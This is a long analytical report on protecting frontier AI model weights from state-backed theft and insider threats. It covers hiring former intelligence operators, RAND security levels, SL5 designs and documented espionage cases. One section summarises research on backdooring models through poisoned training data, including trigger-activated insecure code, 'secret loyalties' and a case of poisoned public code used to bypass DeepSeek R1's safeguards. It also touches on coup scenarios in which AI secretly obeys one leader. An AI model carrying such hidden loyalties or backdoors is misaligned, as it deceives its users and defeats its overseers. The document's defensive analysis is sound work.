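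Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after delivering them, but it later backed away from that claim. Lin found that the only remaining ground specific to Anthropic was "trust". But a month later, in a parallel case under a different law, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the designation was reasonable, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority took seriously the risk that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Case: Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November.

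A department in this position would have had good reason to want a copy of the weights. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them in the government's version and could not directly see how the department used the model. With an unauthorised copy, the department would not have needed a contract and could have trained away any refusals built into the model. Refusals in routine work give a government the same motive. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. An employee who thought the military should have the final say over military technology might have felt justified in helping it get a copy.

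It is less clear which side a former NSA operator would have taken. The NSA kept using Anthropic's most restricted model even though it belongs to the department that blacklisted the company, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic that forced it to pull back Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Defense One (2026) reported that the change could disrupt some of the NSA's work, and parts of the agency did lose access until the administration lifted the restrictions. Loyalty to "the government" therefore predicts little unless we know which part of it a person is loyal to, since someone devoted to the NSA could have wanted Anthropic to win its argument with the White House.

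People also move from AI companies into state agencies. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays a June report by the Financial Times that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model. Either way, they may make friends at the agency and take on duties of secrecy there. A company worried about such ties can't find everyone who has them by screening applicants for state hacking experience.

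### Loyalty hidden inside a model

A disloyal defender could do harm without stealing the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, study attacks that secretly change a model, either to make it less capable or to make it serve the attacker. A crude version might give the model a political slant, which they think ordinary tests would catch fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until it receives a trigger phrase and then, for example, writes insecure code. A "secret loyalty", in which the model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger, would be the hardest to notice.

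Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors feasible already. They think current models lack the awareness and independence that a full secret loyalty would require, but may acquire them soon. The attacker might not need to change much of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In their fairly modest real-world case, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training, and users could then get past the safeguards of its R1 model.

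The person who controls access to model weights is an ideal accomplice for stealing them, but less so for sabotaging a model. Banerjee and Aarne name insiders among the main threats, but they consider poisoned training data the most likely route to sabotage. Security staff don't usually choose training data, so a disloyal one would help a saboteur more by letting someone else change the data or by deleting the record of who changed it.

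Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with an imaginary Chinese operation, but researchers who study how AI might enable a coup worry about domestic leaders. People trying to seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems do much of their work and secretly obey one leader, those refusals matter less. On this view, the home government or a faction of it may be the attacker, so it isn't reassuring that a guard is loyal only to that government.

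Banerjee and Aarne share this fear, but they still recommend government-led exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies test AI companies' security. Those teams would have a defined task, and everyone would know whom they worked for.

### A foreign spy service to everyone else

To most people in the world, the NSA is a foreign spy service. It helped to hack Belgacom, a phone company in Belgium, a US ally. According to Defense One, current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency is testing how well Mythos can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A customer in Brussels or Delhi may reasonably ask whether the person who protects a model's servers would also protect its users' conversations from the NSA. Hiring a former operator can make that question harder for the company to answer, even if the operator behaves perfectly.

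Allied governments have learned that their access to American models depends on Washington. IBTimes UK reports that the administration surprised even the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance when it blocked foreign access to Mythos and Fable in June. American agencies share more with these countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) than with any others. A government that could lose access might want its own copy of the weights, so a former British or Australian operator at an American company could have a conflict too. So could the former Israeli operatives whose advice American researchers have sought. All five kinds of loyalty apply to these people, but the state they served is foreign to the company.

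In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013 and went into exile in Russia, objected on users' behalf. He called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (quoted in Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*). He wrote that there was "only one reason" for such an appointment but did not say what it was. OpenAI said Nakasone would help it respond to "increasingly sophisticated" cyber threats.

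Snowden added a day later, according to The Decoder, that AI combined with two decades of mass surveillance data would "put truly terrible powers in the hands of an unaccountable few". He feared that OpenAI and the NSA would cooperate, which is a different problem from an insider who betrays the company. If OpenAI's leaders wanted to work with the agency, a board member's ties to it would suit them, and any harm would fall on users. Snowden offered no evidence in these posts that Nakasone had secret instructions. Snowden's own career also shows that years of work for the NSA do not guarantee loyalty to it.

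### How much weight to give the worry

Some people accept that these conflicts exist but argue, for several reasons, that they should not keep former operators away from the weights. One reason is that theft by a foreign state is the more likely harm. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) notes that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' cryptographic work. The NSA says of the labs that foreign services are "actively targeting their models, research, and people". The NSA has an interest in the labs believing they need its help, but Anthropic's own account of its defences is not much more reassuring. The US government can already use many of these models under contract, so it has less to gain from stealing them than China does.

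This ranking of the risks seems right for American former operators with no foreign ties. A company that refused their help might slightly lower the chance of a leak to the US government but raise the chance of a leak to China by more. That depends on whether they make foreign theft harder. The reply also doesn't cover a mercenary who sells to a foreign buyer, or a former operator from another country, since in those cases the foreign theft would happen through the person hired to prevent it.

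Another reply is that a government with legal powers does not need a mole. RAND's list of attack methods includes a military takeover of the building, which the American government could carry out inside the United States far more easily than anyone else. The loyalties of Anthropic's security staff made no difference in 2026, when that government shut the company out of contracts, threatened to compel it to supply its models, and restricted exports of them.

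But managers learn of a legal demand, lawyers can challenge it, and a judge may reject it, as Lin did. Secret help from an insider avoids all three, so it would be most attractive to officials who expected to lose in court or who were acting without authority. People who study coups worry about the same situation. The reply is therefore strong only if the government acts openly and within the law, and a loyal insider would do the most damage when it does not. None of the reports on the 2026 disputes accuses an American agency of trying to steal weights.

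Many people would also welcome more government oversight of such powerful models. VandeHei calls the NSA's secret reviews "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models. AI companies largely police themselves, so a guard who told the government about a neglected flaw might serve the public. Managers at OpenAI, for example, reportedly left two serious flaws unfixed for months after learning of them.

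But an employee's private contacts are a poor way to provide that oversight. The agency learns only what one person chooses to pass on, and neither the company nor the public can check whether it is true or what the agency does with it. Someone who wants the NSA to examine new models has good reason to prefer a published scheme, such as the June order with its 30-day period, over informal contact with an employee. The people who run such a scheme can also be held to its limits.

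A company must decide how much evidence it needs before it treats someone as a risk. The government's treatment of Anthropic is an awkward precedent. The department's own counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting the company before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and the department had identified no supply chain risk before March 2026. Lin looked for a concrete basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models and found none. The appeals court majority gave more weight to what might go wrong in a war. A company that barred every former state hacker on suspicion alone would be making the kind of judgement that Anthropic is fighting in court. For jobs with narrow access, Lin's standard seems fairer and loses less talent. But the possible loss from giving someone unsupervised control of the weights is so large that a company can reasonably refuse it to a former state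 hacker without any evidence of disloyalty, and it should refuse it to its other employees too.

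## The case that engineering and counterintelligence matter more than attack experience

If nobody should have unsupervised control of the weights, a company needs engineers to build systems that never give anyone that control, and counterintelligence officers to watch the people who run those systems. On this third view, both kinds of expertise matter more than experience attacking networks.

Even if only former operators know the secret attack methods, a company can block some of them without that knowledge. Removing a program, or never installing a network connection, protects against every flaw in it, including those that former operators aren't free to describe. An attacker also needs to find only one way in, so a career spent finding ways in doesn't necessarily teach someone how to close all of them.

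### Leaving a thief little to attack

A system's attack surface is all the places where an intruder could interact with it. Reducing the attack surface is the main theme of RAND's SL3. RAND quotes Mark Dowd, a researcher known for finding software flaws, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and the particular bug is a detail.

The simplest way to shrink it is to keep fewer copies of the weights. In May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their laptops. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in a few central stores and letting at most 20 people copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy.

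Staff can also work with a model without seeing its weights. Researchers can often use an interface nearly as limited as the one customers use, which takes in text and returns text. For some kinds of training, RAND suggests two functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the results of its last layer. The other takes gradients, numbers that show how small changes would affect the result, and passes them back through the model to its input.

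It is hard to tell which functions are safe. Even a function that returns a single weight could leak them all if a short script called it repeatedly. RAND warns that an engineer who can choose how the model's error is calculated and see the result could also extract the weights. Someone who trains models would probably spot these risks sooner than someone who breaks into networks. Some work can't be done through a narrow interface, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need the full weights. For that work, RAND would use either a machine with a strict limit on its output or an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave.

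At SL4 the output limit covers every connection, and hardware such as a low-capacity cable enforces it. RAND suggests limiting the data sent out in a year to about 5 percent of the weights' size. The limit works the same way whether a thief uses a zero-day or bribes an engineer, so its designers don't have to predict the method of attack.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing does this inside a sealed part of the chip that an intruder can't read, even after taking control of the rest of the machine. The sealed part creates the decryption key and never releases it. It runs only programs that carry an approved digital signature, and the approved program decrypts the weights, computes the model's answer and outputs nothing else. The hardware can also prove to a remote computer which program it is running.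 Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how this could protect both the model and its users' data.

People can still change the programs, so SL3 requires two people to approve every change to sensitive code, with no override. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours. Without the delay, an intruder who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

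From SL3 upwards, RAND requires independent layers of security in case an attacker gets past some of the defences. A layer counts as independent only if it should still hold after all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any one fails, the company has to treat the whole system as having failed.

### What RAND's experts agreed on

RAND's experts argued most about the measures at SL4 and SL5 that would slow research down. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which matter most.

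They agreed overwhelmingly on two things, which many of them raised independently. One was modern, well-built security foundations, which let a security team see and control what happens on its systems. The other was confidential computing, although in 2024 it wasn't yet ready for everyday use on AI chips.

Both are engineering, so this is good evidence for the third view, but it has limits. RAND does not say how many of its interviewees had attacked systems professionally, and people who build defences may tend to recommend what they know how to build. Sound foundations also help against attackers at every level, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what it takes to stop the most capable states.

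### Designs for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft by the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed plan for stopping those states. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

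In their design, the company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Smaller networks inside it, called "Weight Enclaves", hold the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed, and nobody may write code interactively there. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run elsewhere on the network, in confined machines. Anything over an enclave's output limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this would make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

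The draft seldom names the professions it would need, but the controls make most of them fairly clear.

| What the draft requires | What it is for | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips that lock the host computer out of their memory | An intruder who controls the server can't read the weights | Chip designers, firmware engineers, cryptographers |
| A physical limit on what leaves each enclave | A theft that nobody notices still takes too long | Network engineers, machine-learning engineers |
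| Two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites | A flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic | Cryptographers, network engineers |
| Shielded rooms and server racks | Radio signals from the machines don't reach a listener | Architects, builders, radio engineers |
| X-rays and electrical tests of critical parts | Staff find fakes and tampering before the parts go into use | Hardware testers, purchasing staff |
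| Screening of all data that comes in from outside | Poisoned data doesn't reach the models | Machine-learning researchers |
| Five levels of vetting and monitoring for staff | The company notices a spy or a compromised employee | Investigators, counterintelligence officers, employment lawyers |
| Regular attempts to get data out | The company finds the routes its designers missed | Red teams |

Only the last of these is plainly an attacker's job. But this draft of the standard covers only work that has to begin years ahead, such as putting up buildings and ordering chips. A company can hire a red team much later, so the draft probably understates the attacker's share of the work.

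A company that wants chips with better security features has to get them into the design before the maker finalises it, because former operators can't add them afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor to isolate their memory, and that makers of commercial chips don't claim their chips resist physical attack. People who have secured supercomputers may also know more about AI data centres than people who have broken into office networks. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, starts from supercomputing because AI data centres took much of their architecture from it.

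RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has the narrower aim of protecting trained models while people use them. Its design divides the data centre into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification, and leaves out every feature the job doesn't need.

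RAND says that companies could now build such a centre with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it thought SL5 was out of reach. These centres would have to run fixed software and allow few connections and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and trials rather than for ordinary customers. They also would not protect a model during training. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

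### Watching the people

Engineering can't remove everyone who works with the weights, and a foreign service that can't get past the technical defences will target the staff. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide that they work for a state and make up a story to suit the target. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might hear from someone who claims to be trying to slow it down. A recruiter might also ask for a small favour, such as a copy of one file, and then threaten to tell the employer about it.

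RAND cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data out. In almost 40 percent of cases, colleagues had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. Someone has to persuade staff to report such behaviour and then connect the reports, which takes patience and tact more than hacking skill.

At SL3, RAND recommends screening everyone with access to the weights every six months. It also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it, though many experts think such traps don't work. For SL4, it recommends a screening program like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons.

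Research ideas need this kind of protection even more than weights do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that technical controls alone can't protect these ideas, because a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

After Snowden's leaks in 2013, the NSA began to monitor staff for unusual activity and to require two people to sign off on risky tasks. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer in the aftermath, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats" (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025).

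An AI company would find it harder to vet staff well. Thiergart and colleagues propose a questionnaire modelled on the one for American security clearances, plus interviews with the applicant and referees for the two most sensitive levels. Only people at the top level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. But a company can use only sources legally open to private employers, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to stop one of the most capable states. They think companies may need the government's help.

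Counterintelligence raises the loyalty problem again, because its experienced officers also mostly come from state agencies. They learn which employees have debts, affairs or relatives abroad, and a government that wanted a source inside the company would find that at least as useful as a map of its network. So the third view avoids the loyalty problem only for the engineering half of the work. It helps that few people need the strictest treatment. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs wouldn't require direct access to the full weights.

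### What the spy agencies lost

Two of the agencies with the best hackers failed to keep their own hacking tools safe, which suggests that skill in attack is not enough to protect secrets.

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had taken the material a year earlier from the network where the CIA's hacking unit developed its tools. The task force could say only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because nobody had been monitoring what users did on that network. It added that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks.

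In 2018 the authorities identified the suspect as Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee who had helped write the agency's hacking tools. The first jury could not agree on the most serious charges, according to TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor*. A second jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for the theft and other crimes. The leak led the CIA to shut down some operations, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*.

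The task force called the unit's everyday security "woefully lax". Users shared administrators' passwords, any user could reach most of the tools, and nothing effective stopped anyone from copying files to a portable drive. RAND forbids shared passwords even at SL1, the level meant to keep out amateurs. The unit's own network fell short of that level, although its staff built tools for breaking into other countries' networks.

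The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got the "Gold folder", which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected than the rest, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy out. This slightly supports the idea of using the size of model weights to make them harder to steal, although the CIA knew too little about the theft to be sure.

In August 2016, seven months after Joyce's talk on how to keep the NSA out of a network, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's own hacking tools. The next year, attackers built one of the stolen exploits into WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and, according to RAND, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The case shows that an agency full of expert attackers can lose its secrets, but it doesn't show which defence was missing, because nobody has publicly established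 how the group got the tools.

Defenders of former operators can fairly blame these failures on management, as the CIA's task force largely did. It found that the agency had been slow to add safeguards "that we knew were necessary", that no single officer had the power to make every system secure, and that different departments failed to act together on warning signs about staff. The hacking unit's job was to build weapons quickly, and its members might have done much better at security if that had been their job.

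This reply counters the idea that attack experience is useless for defence, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to put operators in charge. The unit had spent years exploiting other people's careless habits, yet the task force blamed the unit's own culture, which put "creativity and collaboration" ahead of security. That sounds much like the culture of an AI company.

Vault 7 also complicates the case for engineering. The breached network was officially accredited and met all of the CIA's requirements at the time, so a company could meet a written standard and still be easy to steal from. In the draft SL5 standard, the company's own security chief certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues admit they don't know how much assurance this gives.

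### What the builders miss

Designs can also fail in ways that their builders didn't foresee. Confidential computing, the measure that RAND's experts most wanted, has a poor record here. Cybernetica (2025), an Estonian research company, keeps a list of known weaknesses in SGX, Intel's early version of the technology. Every revision of the list since December 2021 has added more weaknesses, and the latest has a new section on attacks that extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use. Intel employs very good engineers, but it took people trying to break the chips to find many of these flaws.

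Mathematical proof doesn't remove the problem, because it shows only that a component matches its specification. If the specification ignores power use, a thief can extract secrets by measuring it, even though the proof is valid. Systematic design methods have a similar gap. In *Applying STPA*, Comer and Young (2026) used a safety engineering method to plan the defence of an AI data centre against a hostile state. The method helped them turn broad goals into concrete plans, but they found they needed subject specialists to refine those plans accurately.

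Those specialists need not have worked for a state. University researchers found many of the flaws in SGX, and Dowd's remark about attack surfaces came from a talk on finding bugs. But Thiergart and colleagues did consult former state hackers, and their acknowledgements include Joyce. They also think like attackers in places. For example, they warn that a thief might get data out by combining several operations that are each permitted, and that current chips have no defence against this.

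So engineers and investigators would do most of the work of protecting weights, but they need people with attack experience to check it, preferably before the chipmaker finalizes its design. At that stage, the checkers can look for mistakes in the plans without access to the weights.

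## What state-backed attackers have done to AI companies

Whether a company needs people with attack experience depends partly on what its attackers do. Former operators offer rare expertise against attackers who break in through secret software flaws, but an investigator may be more useful against those who bribe employees or plant their own people among job applicants. The public record since 2023 includes both kinds of attack, along with a way of copying a model that involves neither.

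There are few documented cases to draw on. Some of the best-documented involve companies that supply or use AI rather than build leading models, and in several of those nobody has shown that a state was responsible. The chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about state-backed theft, says that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Strider has a commercial interest in that view, and the cases only partly support it.

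### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. OpenAI said it had used its own models to study the device and identify the employee who had planted it a few days earlier. It fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

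According to the criminal complaint, the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. He had also repeatedly used an office tool to look up the company's addresses and its meeting rooms, including their capacity and bookings. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him going in and checking behind the television. The complaint also says he left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building, with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in it.

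It is much less clear that a state was involved. Alfozan is charged with using a device to intercept conversations, which doesn't depend on who would have heard the recordings, and the complaint does not allege spying. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors, arguing against bail, cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

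The Saudi theory has since weakened. On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan to leave jail on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence's motion, which said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that their investigation was not finished, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

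Planting the recorder took no hacking skill. Whoever did it had to get into a room, find a powered port, and come back later. A door that opened only for authorised staff would probably have prevented it, and an investigator who saw the odd queries and the camera footage together might have asked about them sooner. A former operator could have warned OpenAI about the USB port, much as Nevo warns about USB cables, but OpenAI found the device within days anyway.

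The engineering that protects weights would not have stopped someone from recording a meeting. Companies have responded partly by restricting physical access to their offices. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" and keeps its private meeting rooms apart from the public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

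### Employees who already have access

Employees can steal files they already have access to without breaking in. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, with stealing AI trade secrets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, lists the case among the breaches that have worried lawmakers. Trade secrets can help a rival build its own models, so strict controls on the weights would have protected only part of what Google had to lose.

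A case at Twitter did not involve AI but shows how a state can use a company's employees. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, and a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* alleges that they helped look up private information in certain users' accounts and give it to Saudi representatives. A jury later convicted Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent, laundering money and falsifying records, but acquitted him on five fraud counts, according to the department's summary of *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

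The Twitter case makes the Saudi theory about OpenAI more believable in general, but it is not evidence against Alfozan. It is more useful as a warning that software that watches for intruders may miss an employee who looks up accounts with a valid password. Engineers can reduce the damage by letting each person open only the records their job requires. Someone still has to notice when an employee keeps opening records for no good reason and find out why, which is an investigator's work.

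### Applicants with false identities

A state can also try to get its own people hired. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join. In the sentence Constantin quotes from the filing, Anthropic does not say who the applicants worked for, how many there were or whether any were hired.

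Amazon, which rents computing power to AI companies, says it has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, roughly double its tally a year before (DiMolfetta, 2026). CJ Moses, an Amazon security executive, said applicants now use AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

The rise might mean that more North Koreans are applying, that Amazon has become better at spotting them, or both. The count leaves out the people Amazon missed, who matter most. It also doesn't show what the applicants wanted. Some may only want a salary, but once hired they can reach the same systems as someone who came for the weights, and they may later receive new orders.

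Experience breaking into networks is little help in catching a false applicant. Recruiters can call past employers on numbers they find independently, and check that the person who starts work is the one they interviewed. If a false applicant is still hired, technical controls limit what they can take. At a company that meets RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), a planted engineer could not copy the weights without approval from several colleagues.

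### Watching staff from outside

In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a Russian, Igor Andreevich D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow and stalking employees of Palantir, an American company that sells data and AI software to armies and spy agencies. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that he entered the United States illegally from Mexico after someone recruited him through the messaging service Telegram.

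D'iu's handlers gave him "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive. These listed home addresses, relatives, career histories and assessments of each person's strengths and weaknesses. He pretended to deliver food to see who answered the door, and he photographed laptop screens at cafés near Palantir's office in Palo Alto. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could control remotely to "collect data from any Company employees in range". The court filings do not show whether the handlers obtained any data this way.

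The operation was discovered because an employee noticed D'iu following her. He followed her for nearly 30 miles, making illegal turns and running a red light as she tried to get away, until she called the emergency number and found a police car. Palantir gave the police footage of his rented car outside its office on earlier days. D'iu told the police he had wanted to ask her on a date. Investigators traced him partly through accounts in his own name, which he had used to search for employees' addresses and ways around border checkpoints.

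The evidence of a state's involvement is much stronger than in the OpenAI case. An FBI official says the Russian government recruited, directed and funded D'iu, who received three cash payments of $15,000. D'iu told investigators that his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland". An American official called it a "state-sponsored operation" prompted by Palantir's help to Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). No court has tested these claims either. If they are true, the motive was the war rather than the technology, so the case doesn't show that Russia is after model weights. But a recruiter would want the same kind of file on an engineer's relatives and weaknesses before approaching someone who works with model weights.

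Martin reports the FBI's view that Russian intelligence services increasingly use criminals and other "disposable agents" abroad. These agents are careless and so easier to catch, but the state loses very little when they are arrested. Attack experience is relevant to only one part of this operation, the Wi-Fi equipment. A former operator could say what that equipment was able to collect, and engineers could make sure company laptops encrypt everything they send. Countering the rest required staff who knew what to report and someone who took their reports seriously.

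The affair at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, is harder to classify because it may not have involved a spy at all. Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after revelations of extramarital affairs, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. Members of Congress then questioned him about Alice Huang, a former lover and an executive at a company called Megaspeed, whom some people suspected of being a Chinese agent.

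Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) says the FBI told officials that American intelligence does not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. It also says the CIA found no clear sign that she had held or passed on sensitive national security information, and that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an obvious interest in this account, but the American evidence doesn't clearly contradict it. CNA's *Nvidia's Huang faces US Congress grilling over spy scandal* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's board, senior US officials assured it that Huang's return posed no security risk. The board's own investigation is unfinished.

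Two details matter for AI companies even if Alice Huang had no link to any spy service. Jensen Huang said the government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, a warning officials give someone they think a foreign service may be approaching. Officials may have had nothing to warn him about. When a senator asked whether he still used the phone and laptop she had been able to access, he said he had returned them to the company and would cooperate with a forensic examination, according to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). Executives seldom have login access to the weights, but they can overrule the people who do, and few security teams find it easy to ask a chief executive about a relationship.

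Jensen Huang also conceded that Nvidia's chips had probably reached China through smuggling, which would make stolen weights easier to run there.

### Network intrusions

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. The Cipher Brief names no attacker, so the breach can't count as evidence of what states do. It does show that secrets end up in engineers' messages, which an isolated network for the weights doesn't protect. Ordinary office security would protect them, through strong logins, private channels for sensitive projects and automatic deletion of old messages. The small Indian firm that broke into OpenAI in 2026 shows that this kind of access doesn't require a state's budget.

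Operations against other targets show more about what states can do. Chinese operations have breached Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecoms companies. The Microsoft attackers are known as Storm-0558 and the telecoms attackers as Salt Typhoon. The telecoms breach was so severe that American officials advised people to switch to encrypted messaging. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that activity linked to China rose by 150 percent in 2024, and that some industries faced three times as many attacks as the year before. CrowdStrike can count only what it detects, so the true increase could be larger or smaller.

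The Cipher Brief uses these cases to argue that China has the means to steal an AI company's unreleased models, though it does not claim that either group has reached one. The inference is reasonable because AI companies depend on the same kinds of provider, and even a company with excellent defences can be exposed through them. Microsoft, for example, rents out computers that run AI models. An intruder inside a phone company may be able to see whom an engineer calls, and perhaps read login codes sent by text message.

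Attack experience seems most useful here. Someone who has run such an operation would first look for suppliers that already have access to the company, as the SolarWinds attackers did, rather than attack the company directly. The remedies are mostly engineering, such as using confidential computing on rented machines and replacing texted login codes with physical security keys.

North Korea has used software suppliers in a similar way. In July 2026, Amazon linked one North Korean group to four compromises of open-source software dating back to 2025, a larger campaign than was publicly known, DiMolfetta reported in *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (2026). AI companies rely heavily on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. In *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (2026), Ofonagoro identifies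 the group as Sapphire Sleet and reports that all four attacks went through npm, a public library of ready-made code.

The weak point was the accounts of maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who each look after a piece of shared code. An attacker who takes over one of these accounts can publish a harmful version of the code under a name that thousands of companies trust, and many of their systems will install it automatically. These reports contain no sign that the campaign reached an AI developer. The attribution comes from a single source, Amazon, which can see a large share of the internet's traffic.

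An AI company can protect itself by pinning each software package to an exact version, waiting before it accepts new versions, and testing updates on machines that can't reach the weights. These routine engineering practices work against any group that attacks through software packages.

### Copying a model through normal access

Some rivals may not need to break in or recruit anyone, because they can become customers and distill the model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student's developer writes many questions, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. The developer then trains the student to predict each reply from its question, one token at a time. At each step the student assigns a probability *p* to the teacher's next token, and training changes the student's weights to reduce the total of −log *p* over all the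 replies. A token given a probability of 50 percent adds 0.69 to the total, and one given 90 percent adds only 0.11. As the total falls, the student's answers become more like the teacher's.

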